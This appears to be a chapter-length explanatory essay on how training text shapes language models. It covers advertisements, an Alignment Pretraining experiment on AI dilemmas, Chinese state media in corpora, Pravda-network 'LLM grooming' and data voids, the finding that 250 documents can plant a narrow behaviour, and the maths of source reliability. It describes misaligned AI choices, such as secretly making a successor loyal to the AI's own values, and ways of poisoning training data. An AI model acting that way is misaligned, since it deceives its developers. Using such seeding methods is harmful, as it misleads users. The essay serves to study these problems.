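Suppose a base model is trained on a corpus containing millions of advertisements, and someone asks it, in neutral words, which mattress to buy. Aurora's maker wrote 60% of the mattress advertisements, Borealis's maker wrote 30%, and Cirrus's maker wrote 10%. Each company always recommends its own mattress. Independent reviewers recommend Cirrus half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

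A neutral question looks more like the start of a forum thread than an advertisement, so give the advertisers a combined weight of 0.2 and the reviewers 0.8. The mixture formula then predicts these recommendations:

| Mattress | Reviewers only | Reviewers and advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 25% | 32% |
| Borealis | 25% | 26% |
| Cirrus | 50% | 42% |

The advertisements shift the answers toward the company that bought the most of them. This is a persuasive default, but a mild one, because the model still recommends the reviewers' favourite most often. If the prompt read like an advertisement's headline, the advertisers' weight might rise to 0.9, and the model would recommend the Aurora about 57% of the time. That would be persuasive skill, because the prompt called for an advertisement.

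Both results could occur without the model inheriting an aim. The advertisers want incompatible things, and the model reproduces all of their recommendations in proportion. Even if Aurora's maker had written every mattress advertisement in the corpus, we couldn't tell from the recommendation alone whether the model had adopted the company's aim or only learned the wording of its advertisements. That would take something like the test with the repair business.

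Among the experiments that Andreas reviews, the one on the network trained on Amazon reviews comes closest to a case of persuasive intent, since many product reviews argue for or against buying something. One unit switched the network's writing between praise and criticism, which looks like persuasive skill that can be used for or against a product. However, the experimenters weren't testing whether the network had a lasting aim to sell, and reviewers have less reason than advertisers to push one product.

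Post-training could easily outweigh the effect of the advertisements on an assistant, as it seems to do with politics. The assistant will probably give balanced comparisons if its developer rewards those, or sales pitches if its developer rewards sales, whatever the base model would have recommended.

### Text about AI and the conduct of models

A model playing the role of an AI might use text that describes AI systems as a guide to how to behave. In a small demonstration cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, even though this training had included no examples of German replies.

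Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the corpus. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced serious dilemmas. The AI behaved well in one set of invented documents and badly in the other.

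The invented documents took many forms, including news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of them.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning it goes against the developers' intentions. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, but not the other 1,503.

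The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the post-trained versions, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Base, covered questions | Base, other questions | Post-trained, covered questions | Post-trained, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
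| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

On the covered questions, favourable documents lowered the base model's rate by about 36 percentage points, and a gap of 24 points remained after post-training. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training but only 6 points after it.

The unfavourable documents slightly raised the base model's rate, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

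The timing of the documents also mattered. When the researchers added the unfavourable documents only in the final one billion tokens, the base model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time, and 42.6% of the time after post-training. Adding favourable documents at the same stage reduced the rate to 0.9%, or 9.4% after post-training. This took about a tenth as much invented text as the original version.

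A rate near 50% is hard to interpret. A model that guesses will choose the misaligned action half the time, and so will a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to favour one position, which may account for some of its 44.7%. The gap between ordinary and filtered text may therefore exaggerate the harm done by existing writing about AI. Guessing can't explain rates of 9% or 73.5%.

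### Why adding text did more than removing it

After filtering, a model has read almost nothing about AI in dangerous situations, so it has to work out how an AI would act from everything else it knows. Favourable documents give it a description of how an AI acts in those situations. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of these documents the AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so the model also learns which considerations count against the action. Combining filtering with favourable documents lowered the rate on covered questions to 4.2% in the base model and 7.3% after post-training, only slightly better than adding the documents alone.

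The documents also resembled the test. For each covered question, roughly 2,800 favourable documents described similar situations. The model improved on questions the documents didn't cover, so it hadn't just memorised answers. But one language model wrote all the questions, using texts on AI safety, so the covered and uncovered questions probably have much in common.

The researchers also tried favourable fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. They think the main reason may be that those documents were more similar to the test, though stories also spend many words on plot and scenery.

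The favourable documents made little difference to general personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They did lower the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most such differences between the models. So the models seem to have learned from the documents mainly how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma.

The results may also not generalise far, because the researchers trained each model only once, used fairly simple post-training, and tested multiple-choice answers instead of actions. Olmo 2, a public model of similar size, chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the covered questions under the same prompt, so a model can reach a low rate without special documents.

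Even so, the experiment is good evidence that descriptions of AI can change how a model behaves by default when it plays the part of an AI. It isn't evidence that models inherit authors' aims, because the researchers commissioned the documents about badly behaved AI to test a hypothesis and didn't want an AI that deceives its developers. The behaviour of the characters in those documents changed the models' choices.

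People who publish warnings about deceptive AI generally want to prevent it. If their warnings make a model more likely to deceive, the text has worked against their aim. By the same reasoning, a million articles about AI shopping assistants that secretly favour their sponsors would be more likely to make an assistant secretly promote products than a million mattress advertisements, which would mostly teach it how companies describe mattresses.

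Researchers still disagree about how much existing warnings matter. In a comment on *the void*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with nearly all of the essay but disagreed that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect. The experiment gives his view some support. On the covered questions, after post-training, removing almost all text about AI had only about a quarter of the effect of adding favourable text.

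### Writing for future models

Some authors now write with future models in mind. Dan Kagan-Kans describes the practice in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, 2025), where the economist Tyler Cowen gives his reasons. Cowen wants more influence over the world, he wants to teach models about things he cares about, and he thinks everyone who writes is already writing for AI. The blogger Sean Goedecke has written more to get his work into the training data early, so that models will pass his ideas on to other readers.

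In *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Alexander distinguishes three aims of people who write for AI models. They may want to teach models what they know, convince models of what they believe, or leave enough of themselves in the text for a later system to simulate them.

Alexander accepts that teaching can work for now, since ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own posts. But he expects the benefit to last only a few years, until models can review the evidence on a topic as well as he can. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, the essayist Gwern (2024) therefore recommends writing down what nobody has recorded, rather than summarising documents that models can already read. His ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, including all the mistakes and tricks, in an African language that hardly appears online.

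Alexander dislikes the thought of being simulated. He hates models' imitations of his style and isn't sure a copy with his opinions would really be him. He likes the idea that a model of him might shift an AI toward his values more, but he argues that an AI that consulted simulated people about their values would presumably already have his basic commitments, such as fairness and freedom. His more personal values are the kind he thinks nobody should impose on others.

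The hope of convincing models comes closest to passing on persuasive intent, but Alexander doubts it for several reasons. If someone wrote an essay in favour of atheism, for example, developers would still train models to be neutral, because they regard religion as too sensitive to leave to the corpus. Whatever other values they trained in would influence the models' religious opinions too. If developers didn't interfere and a model averaged everything it had read, one essay would make little difference among thousands of years of religious writing. If the model thought the question through for itself, a sufficiently intelligent one wouldn't need the essay. Writing to convince models works only if a good essay can outweigh a much larger amount of worse text and still add something to the model's own reasoning, and Alexander doesn't see what theory of AI would predict this. Goedecke agrees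 that trying to shape a model's personality is pointless.

The averaging argument is strong for popular subjects. A 3,000-word essay is about 4,000 tokens, less than a billionth of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. In the final stretch of training, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of favourable documents, equivalent to 125,000 such essays, and their whole corpus was less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3's. Unlike ordinary authors, they could also choose when the model saw their documents.

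The argument is weaker for obscure subjects, where a single author may supply much of the relevant text. Gwern thinks his essay makes up a noticeable share of everything online about writing for language models.

Gwern also doubts that authors can influence models by writing fiction. A model learns that statements in a *Harry Potter* novel are true only in that world, which is why assistants never suggest travelling to work by magic fireplace. Stories produced poor results in *Alignment Pretraining*, which is consistent with this. Some of those stories came from a team led by Aaron Silverbook. Alexander mentions Silverbook's strategy of publishing thousands of related novels as one way for an author to avoid being drowned out.

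Gwern goes further and argues that invented reports about AI usually fail too, because models recognise that they aren't genuine. The experiment suggests otherwise, since a mix of texts that included invented news reports and research papers did change the models' choices. But those models were small, and Gwern expects such tricks to stop working as models improve. If influence depends on volume, organised campaigns that can publish the same message thousands of times have the best chance of succeeding.

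## Coordinated publishing: state media and sites built to influence AI systems

Content is coordinated when many seemingly independent sources repeat material from one origin, as when forty news sites ran the ministry's script. Coordination doesn't require lying or conspiracy. An editor may print the script because the law requires it, because it is free, or because she believes it. Whatever her reason, copying undermines the obvious way to judge a source's reliability, which is to see how many others agree with it.

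Publishers write most coordinated text for people. Chinese newspapers, for example, print government scripts for Chinese readers, and the scripts reach language models only because web crawlers collect newspapers. Since early 2025, researchers have also accused some publishers of writing mainly for the models. Either practice can put the same sentences into a corpus, but the evidence is much stronger for state media, which researchers have found in training data and whose effect on a model they have tested. They know a good deal about how sites aimed at models publish, but much less about whether those sites affect the models.

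### Chinese state media in a training corpus

The most thorough work on state media is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), which contains six studies, five of them on China.

They began with two collections of text of known origin, which they call state-coordinated media. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

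They compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, by looking for shared runs of five words. Two documents scored 0 if they shared no such run and 1 if they contained the same runs in the same proportions, and a score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two assistants read sample pairs scoring just above 0.2. One judged that in 86% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common original, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%.

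About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate. Pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. They also made a fairer comparison by searching for Wikipedia's text wherever it appears, and found a ratio of 12 to one.

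CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but the matches survived because few of them were reprints. Matched pages typically mixed a passage of official wording with other material, and often had no single subject. Only 12% of them came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese pages. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer.

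Some of this text comes from newspapers that must carry scripts, but Waight and colleagues think more of it comes from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese web. That makes the 1.64% harder to interpret, because a county office that opens its own report with a stock party phrase may still be reporting something that nobody scripted. The true share of state-influenced text is probably higher, though, since the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or controls.

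### From the corpus to the models

Outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, so the team looked for signs of memorisation. They chose the 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words of each, and checked whether it produced the other ten, allowing for small differences. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the sequences. The models completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, such as copyright disclaimers, no more often than the state-coordinated sequences.

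Many of the memorised sequences are strings of party slogans, which any text about Chinese politics might quote. They show that the models were trained on a lot of official language, but not that the training data included the official documents. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from widely printed scripts, and the models could reproduce some of them. Memorisation does not show what stance a model takes, since a model that can complete a slogan may still criticise it.

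To test that, Waight and colleagues trained an existing model further. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had read very little Chinese, and made three versions:

- The first learned from scripted news.
- The second learned from newspaper articles that the state controlled but hadn't scripted, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length.
- The third learned from ordinary web pages in CulturaX, after the team had removed anything resembling state-coordinated text.

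Every version then went through the same brief post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model given only the post-training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the further-trained model more favourable to China, so 50% means no difference.

After 6,400 training examples, the version trained on scripted news had a win rate of almost 80%. The other two also became more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 examples, the three versions gave different answers when asked whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on ordinary web pages said it is, as did the original model. The one trained on unscripted news said it isn't, and described the political system as a hybrid. The one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

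A win rate records how often the answers become more favourable, not by how much. The team also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and the ratings again rose most with scripted news. The pattern reappeared in Llama 3.1 8B. It was strongest for questions in Chinese and spread to Japanese and, somewhat less, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It hardly affected what the model said about other countries.

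Two features of the set-up probably exaggerate the effect. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could make up much of its Chinese-language material on Chinese politics. It was also trained on those articles last, and networks tend to retain recent material better than older material. When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank.

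The team removed duplicates from the scripted set before training, so the experiment also leaves out the repetition that makes coordination distinctive. It therefore measures the effect of what the scripts say, which is slant in the sense of p(x | w, s). The corpus study measures the weight π_s that copying gives the scripts. Nobody has trained one model on a script printed once and another on the same script printed forty times to see how much the copies add.

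### Asking the same question in two languages

If state-coordinated text influences commercial models, its influence should be stronger when a question is asked in Chinese than in English, because a Chinese prompt makes a model more likely to draw on Chinese-language sources. The team asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nobody could tell which language each had come from. Nine assistants who knew Chinese politics chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They picked the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

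When a language model judged answers to a larger set of questions, the figures for China were 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider in each company's larger model. In several of the models, the Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but not consistently to Britain or the United States. If asking in Chinese simply produced politer answers, they should have been more favorable to every government.

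The gap also appeared with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations opened with something about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, rather than information. A student who hands in such an essay passes the slant on to another reader, who has no sign of where it came from.

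In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries where at least 70% of the speakers of the national language live in the country itself, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. In those languages, one state's media policy can affect much of the available text. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its national language favoured the government compared with the English ones. Where the press was freest, the national-language answers either matched the English ones or were slightly more critical.

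### Rival explanations

Chinese speakers may write more favourably about their government than English speakers do because they think better of it. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favourable. Scripts therefore can't explain the whole gap between languages, and nobody knows how much of it they do explain. Ordinary pages may also be favourable partly because censors have deleted critical ones, which would make the state's influence hard to separate from public opinion.

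Post-training may also differ between languages. If a developer does most of its training for balanced answers in English, the assistant's Chinese answers will stay closer to the corpus. The slant would still come from the corpus, but the size of the gap between languages would partly reflect how much effort the developer put into each one. The smaller effect after post-training in Chinese fits this account.

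In the study of 37 countries, something other than press freedom could explain the pattern. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, have little text online, and a model that writes a language poorly might default to bland praise. To check, the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern didn't appear. General blandness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but countries with a controlled press differ from those with a free press in many other ways.

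Developers can influence a model more than the corpus does. Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, whose maker operates under Chinese regulation. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. This agrees with the evidence on political slant, where post-training often mattered more than the web text.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some of them benign, and that they can't compare a commercial model with one trained without state media. They rest their case on how well state influence explains all six results together. Their evidence makes it very likely that commercial models were trained on a lot of state-coordinated text, and it gives good support to the claim that such text can make a model more favourable to the state. It remains uncertain how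 much of a commercial assistant's slant comes from that text.

The published figures are for older models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 generations. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country studies on the newest models available at publication, and report the results on a companion website. A developer could close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before answering it. The influence would remain in the corpus, but comparing languages would no longer measure it.

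Coordinated publishing isn't always harmful. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in 59 countries, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way. They expect an institution, whether a health ministry or a propaganda department, to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its main points consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad.

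### The Pravda network and the claim of deliberate seeding

The Pravda network is a collection of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued that the network was really aimed at language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". According to the online journal Riddle, the group found that the sites published about three million articles a year, almost none of them original, and attracted almost no genuine visitors. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls that the pages were also so awkward to read that their main purpose seemed to be automated collection.

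A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network's stories were already reaching users. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard found that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that leading chatbots repeated its claims in 33% of their answers to NewsGuard's questions. NewsGuard tested live chatbots, which may search the web, so although Meduza's headline refers to training data, the results don't show whether a claim came from training or from a page the chatbot had just found.

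A website with no readers may be written for machines, but its owner may instead be trying to climb the search rankings or impress whoever pays for the work. Its content can also reach people without a chatbot. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* notes that Wikipedia articles have cited the network's pages.

The clearest evidence of intent concerns another operator, the Social Design Agency. The Moscow company is under Western sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files that include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks, meant to influence both people and chatbots. *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, a Spanish version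 of the story in Diario Financiero, reports that a planning paper from January 2026 mentions 200,000 pages for a German project and a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month.

Accounts of the leak disagree on some details. Diario Financiero gives a target of 100 edited articles a month, while watson's *Une fuite révèle les plans de Poutine en Europe*, which draws on a separate analysis by the German site t-online, gives about 500. Both figures are goals in a contractor's plans, so they are evidence of an attempt to influence models but don't establish whether it worked.

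### Seeding or data voids?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubted NewsGuard's result. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full question list or scoring rules, had relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim to debunk it.

They ran their own test on 22 April 2025, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) referred to a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a false claim.

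Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and accounted for 14 of the 34 references to Pravda. Another five closely followed very specific Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia and accounted for the other 20. The remaining three concerned well-known false claims that reputable outlets had already debunked, and none of the answers to them cited Pravda.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had encountered data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. If nobody else has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a search will return the site that made the story up. They think that if the seeding had succeeded, the chatbots would have referred to Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions.

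Thirteen questions are a small sample, and the researchers call the study preliminary. They also distinguish too sharply between seeding and data voids. Someone who invents a story creates the void it fills, because newspapers have no reason to report on an event that never happened. The researchers mention that voids can be artificial, but still treat scarcity of information as the alternative to manipulation. Their test does make it unlikely that mass publishing has a broad effect on what chatbots say about well-covered subjects. The test provides little evidence about training, because it concerned chatbots connected to search engines.

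*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, on data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Of the 128 answers each model gave about contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% and Mistral in 71%.

GDI's figure is far higher than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but much of the difference comes from what each group counted. GDI included answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. Those are about 34% and 20% of all the answers, still far above 5%. The rest of the difference probably arises because GDI chose questions that lacked other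 coverage. Its figures describe the worst case rather than what an ordinary user should expect.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Claude reported the ministry's announcement and said it had found no independent confirmation. A model can therefore handle a dubious claim well or badly even with the same few pages available. GDI also tried an exclusion list, which almost completely removed the listed sites from Claude's search results but didn't clearly change its answers.

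### Ordinary state media in search results

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the largest study of retrieval, suggests that Pravda has received disproportionate attention. Working for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, the researchers collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The share of answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state was 34.6% for questions in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

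In the same test in Sweden, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources, compared with at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. Arabic and Somali are also minority languages in Sweden, so the problem is specific to Russian rather than a general weakness in minority languages.

Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources (about 1%) were to the Pravda network. The assistants much more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state news agency Sputnik and Ruwiki, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia that leaves out criticism of the Kremlin. Those sites are written mainly for human readers. Citations of hostile sources also didn't increase as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a campaign.

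Their results also limit the data-void explanation, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had plenty of alternatives. Wording mattered too. When asked about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, the assistants cited at least one such source in 80% of answers, compared with 57% when asked about minority-language rights. Search engines match the words in a question to the words on a page, and the Russian government describes the subject as "discrimination".

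How often answers cited hostile sources also depended on the assistant. For questions in Russian about Latvia, Gemini cited such sources in 57.5% of its answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search in 16.8%. All four had the same web available, so the differences must come largely from the companies' own systems. The assistants seldom told users who was behind a source. Of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state outlets, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

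A chatbot can cite a state outlet or Pravda without making a false statement. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, and Defence24 notes that the study didn't show any effect on voters. In smaller studies, too, state sources turned up far more often than Pravda. The research group ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of the answers that four chatbots gave about the invasion of Ukraine. When the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, they cited Pravda in two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

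### Pravda in training data

All these tests were about retrieval. The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found 37 archived pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is rapid growth from almost nothing. One monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages belonged to a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. The matched Chinese text was 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. These shares have different denominators, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Pravda could still make up a noticeable part of the text on a narrow subject, especially in a small language.

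DFRLab predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future answers on topics that interest the Russian government. It hasn't observed such a change, and couldn't have with the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, because that model was trained on text up to December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later.

DFRLab therefore tested the model on older material by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, Russia's state broadcaster, that spread a false story about US-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also reproduced a press release from China's state broadcaster.

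The same test failed for a website from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also failed for articles on a network of pro-China sites called Glassbridge, because the crawler had saved those pages without their text. So a model may not learn anything from a page in a public archive, because the archived copy may lack readable text or developers may filter it out.

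The model's recall of the RT article is good evidence that propaganda from a state broadcaster reached its training data. It doesn't show that the model represents the story as true, because a good predictor given the opening of an RT article should continue it in RT's voice either way. The model's output when asked neutrally whether the laboratories existed would be better evidence of the article's influence, but DFRLab didn't report it.

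### What 250 documents can and can't do

DFRLab supports its warning with a study from October 2025, in which Anthropic worked with two British bodies, the Alan Turing Institute and the government's AI Security Institute. The study reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a narrow behaviour in a language model. The number was roughly the same for every model size tested, up to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text.

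The result surprised many people, who had assumed an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus. The finding is a security concern, but it doesn't show that 250 articles can change what a model says about the war in Ukraine.

The planted behaviour was a response to something the rest of the corpus didn't discuss. The 250 documents were therefore the model's only evidence about how to respond, and adding billions of words on other subjects didn't dilute them. This differs from the case of a widely discussed belief, which has a great deal of competing text.

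Suppose a corpus contains a million documents about a claim, and 10% of them affirm it. If someone adds 250 documents that affirm it, the share rises from 10% to 10.02%. Raising it to 50% would take 800,000 added documents. But if the claim is about a village that only 20 documents mention, and none of them affirms the claim, the same 250 documents would make up 93% of the documents on the subject.

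This calculation assumes that a model follows the frequencies in its corpus, which the evidence only partly supports, and that all 250 documents get past the developer's filters. Still, it explains how a few hundred documents can be plenty for one topic but negligible for another. The village is in effect a data void inside the training corpus, so planting an invented event there would be much easier than planting a new opinion about a famous war.

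The same reasoning may explain why Llama 2 changed so much after training on a few thousand scripted articles. Its earlier training data included very little Chinese, so there was little other Chinese text to offset the scripts. A model already trained on millions of Chinese documents about the Communist Party would probably need far more scripted articles to change as much.

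## When the common component can be recovered in principle

Suppose a developer had unlimited text from the same sources and knew exactly how often each source asserts each claim. Whether the developer could tell from those figures which claims are true depends on how the sources' errors relate to one another.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave it only one possible value. Let θ stand for everything unknown, here the state of the world and the habits of every source, and let P_θ be the distribution of text that results. Then θ is identifiable if

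P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′

If two different worlds would produce exactly the same text, we can't tell them apart, however much text we have. Often only some features of θ are identifiable.

### A bias that every source shares

Three newspapers estimate the crowds at two marches:

| | First march | Second march |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Paper B | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Paper C | 40,000 | 60,000 |

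Perhaps 30,000 and 50,000 people came, and A was accurate, B was 5,000 too low and C was 10,000 too high. Or perhaps 20,000 and 40,000 came, and all three papers exaggerated, A by 10,000, B by 5,000 and C by 20,000. Both accounts fit every figure in the table.

The same thing happens with any number of papers and marches. Take the earlier equation for slant without its random error, so that source s answers question j with r_sj = t_j + b_s, the truth plus the source's bias. For any constant k,

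(t_j + k) + (b_s − k) = t_j + b_s

so adding k to every true answer and subtracting it from every bias leaves the whole corpus unchanged. A bias that all sources share is therefore invisible. The reports do settle the differences: the second march was 20,000 larger, and C's figures run 15,000 above B's.

Determining k requires an anchor, a fact known independently of the corpus. If a count from aerial photographs puts the first march at 20,000, the second must have drawn 40,000. One could instead assume that the papers' biases cancel out and take the average report as the truth, but the table provides no way to test that assumption.

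Even the anchor works only because each paper has the same bias at both marches. If the papers exaggerate the size of marches they sympathise with, a count of the first march doesn't help us estimate the size of the second.

A theorem about databases shows that a missing link of this kind can leave a question unanswerable. Thapa and Hernández (2026), in *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining*, consider a company whose billing records list customers by email address and whose support records list them by customer number. If nobody has recorded which address belongs to which number, the company can't tell from these records whether anyone with an overdue bill also has a serious complaint open, because one way of pairing addresses with numbers gives yes and another gives no.

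Thapa and Hernández prove that for every such question there are two worlds that any method using only the shared records can tell apart no better than a coin flip. The method sees the same records in both worlds, so it answers yes with the same probability q in each. Its probability of error is 1 − q where the truth is yes and q where the truth is no, and the larger of these is at least one half. More invoices or a bigger model would not help, but a list matching addresses to numbers would settle the question.

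### What three independent sources reveal

With many yes-or-no questions and sources that err independently, the text reveals much more, including how accurate each source is.

Write +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Y be the true answer and v_i the answer of source i, which is right with probability a_i whether the truth is yes or no. Define c_i = 2a_i − 1, so that c_i is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a source that is always wrong. This is also the average of v_i Y, which is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Nobody can observe that average without knowing Y, but Y² is always 1, so

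v_i v_j = (v_i Y)(v_j Y)

and if the two sources err independently, the average of the product is

E[v_i v_j] = c_i c_j

The left side is observable, because it depends only on how often the two sources agree. Two sources give one equation with two unknowns. Three sources give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

c_1² = E[v_1 v_2] E[v_1 v_3] / E[v_2 v_3]

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that c is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who doesn't know the accuracies observes that sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c_1 = 0.8 and source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives c_2 = 0.6 and c_3 = 0.4.

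*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to label training data without human labellers. To find interviews with Bernie Sanders in television footage, for example, an analyst might combine a face-recognition program with a search for his name in the captions. Neither is reliable alone, and the method estimates how much to trust each.

The accuracies also determine how to combine conflicting answers. Suppose yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and source 1 (90% accurate) says yes while the other two (80% and 70% accurate) say no. Source 1's answer favors yes by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the other two answers together favor no by a factor of (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 9.3. No is therefore slightly more likely, even though source 1 is the most accurate.

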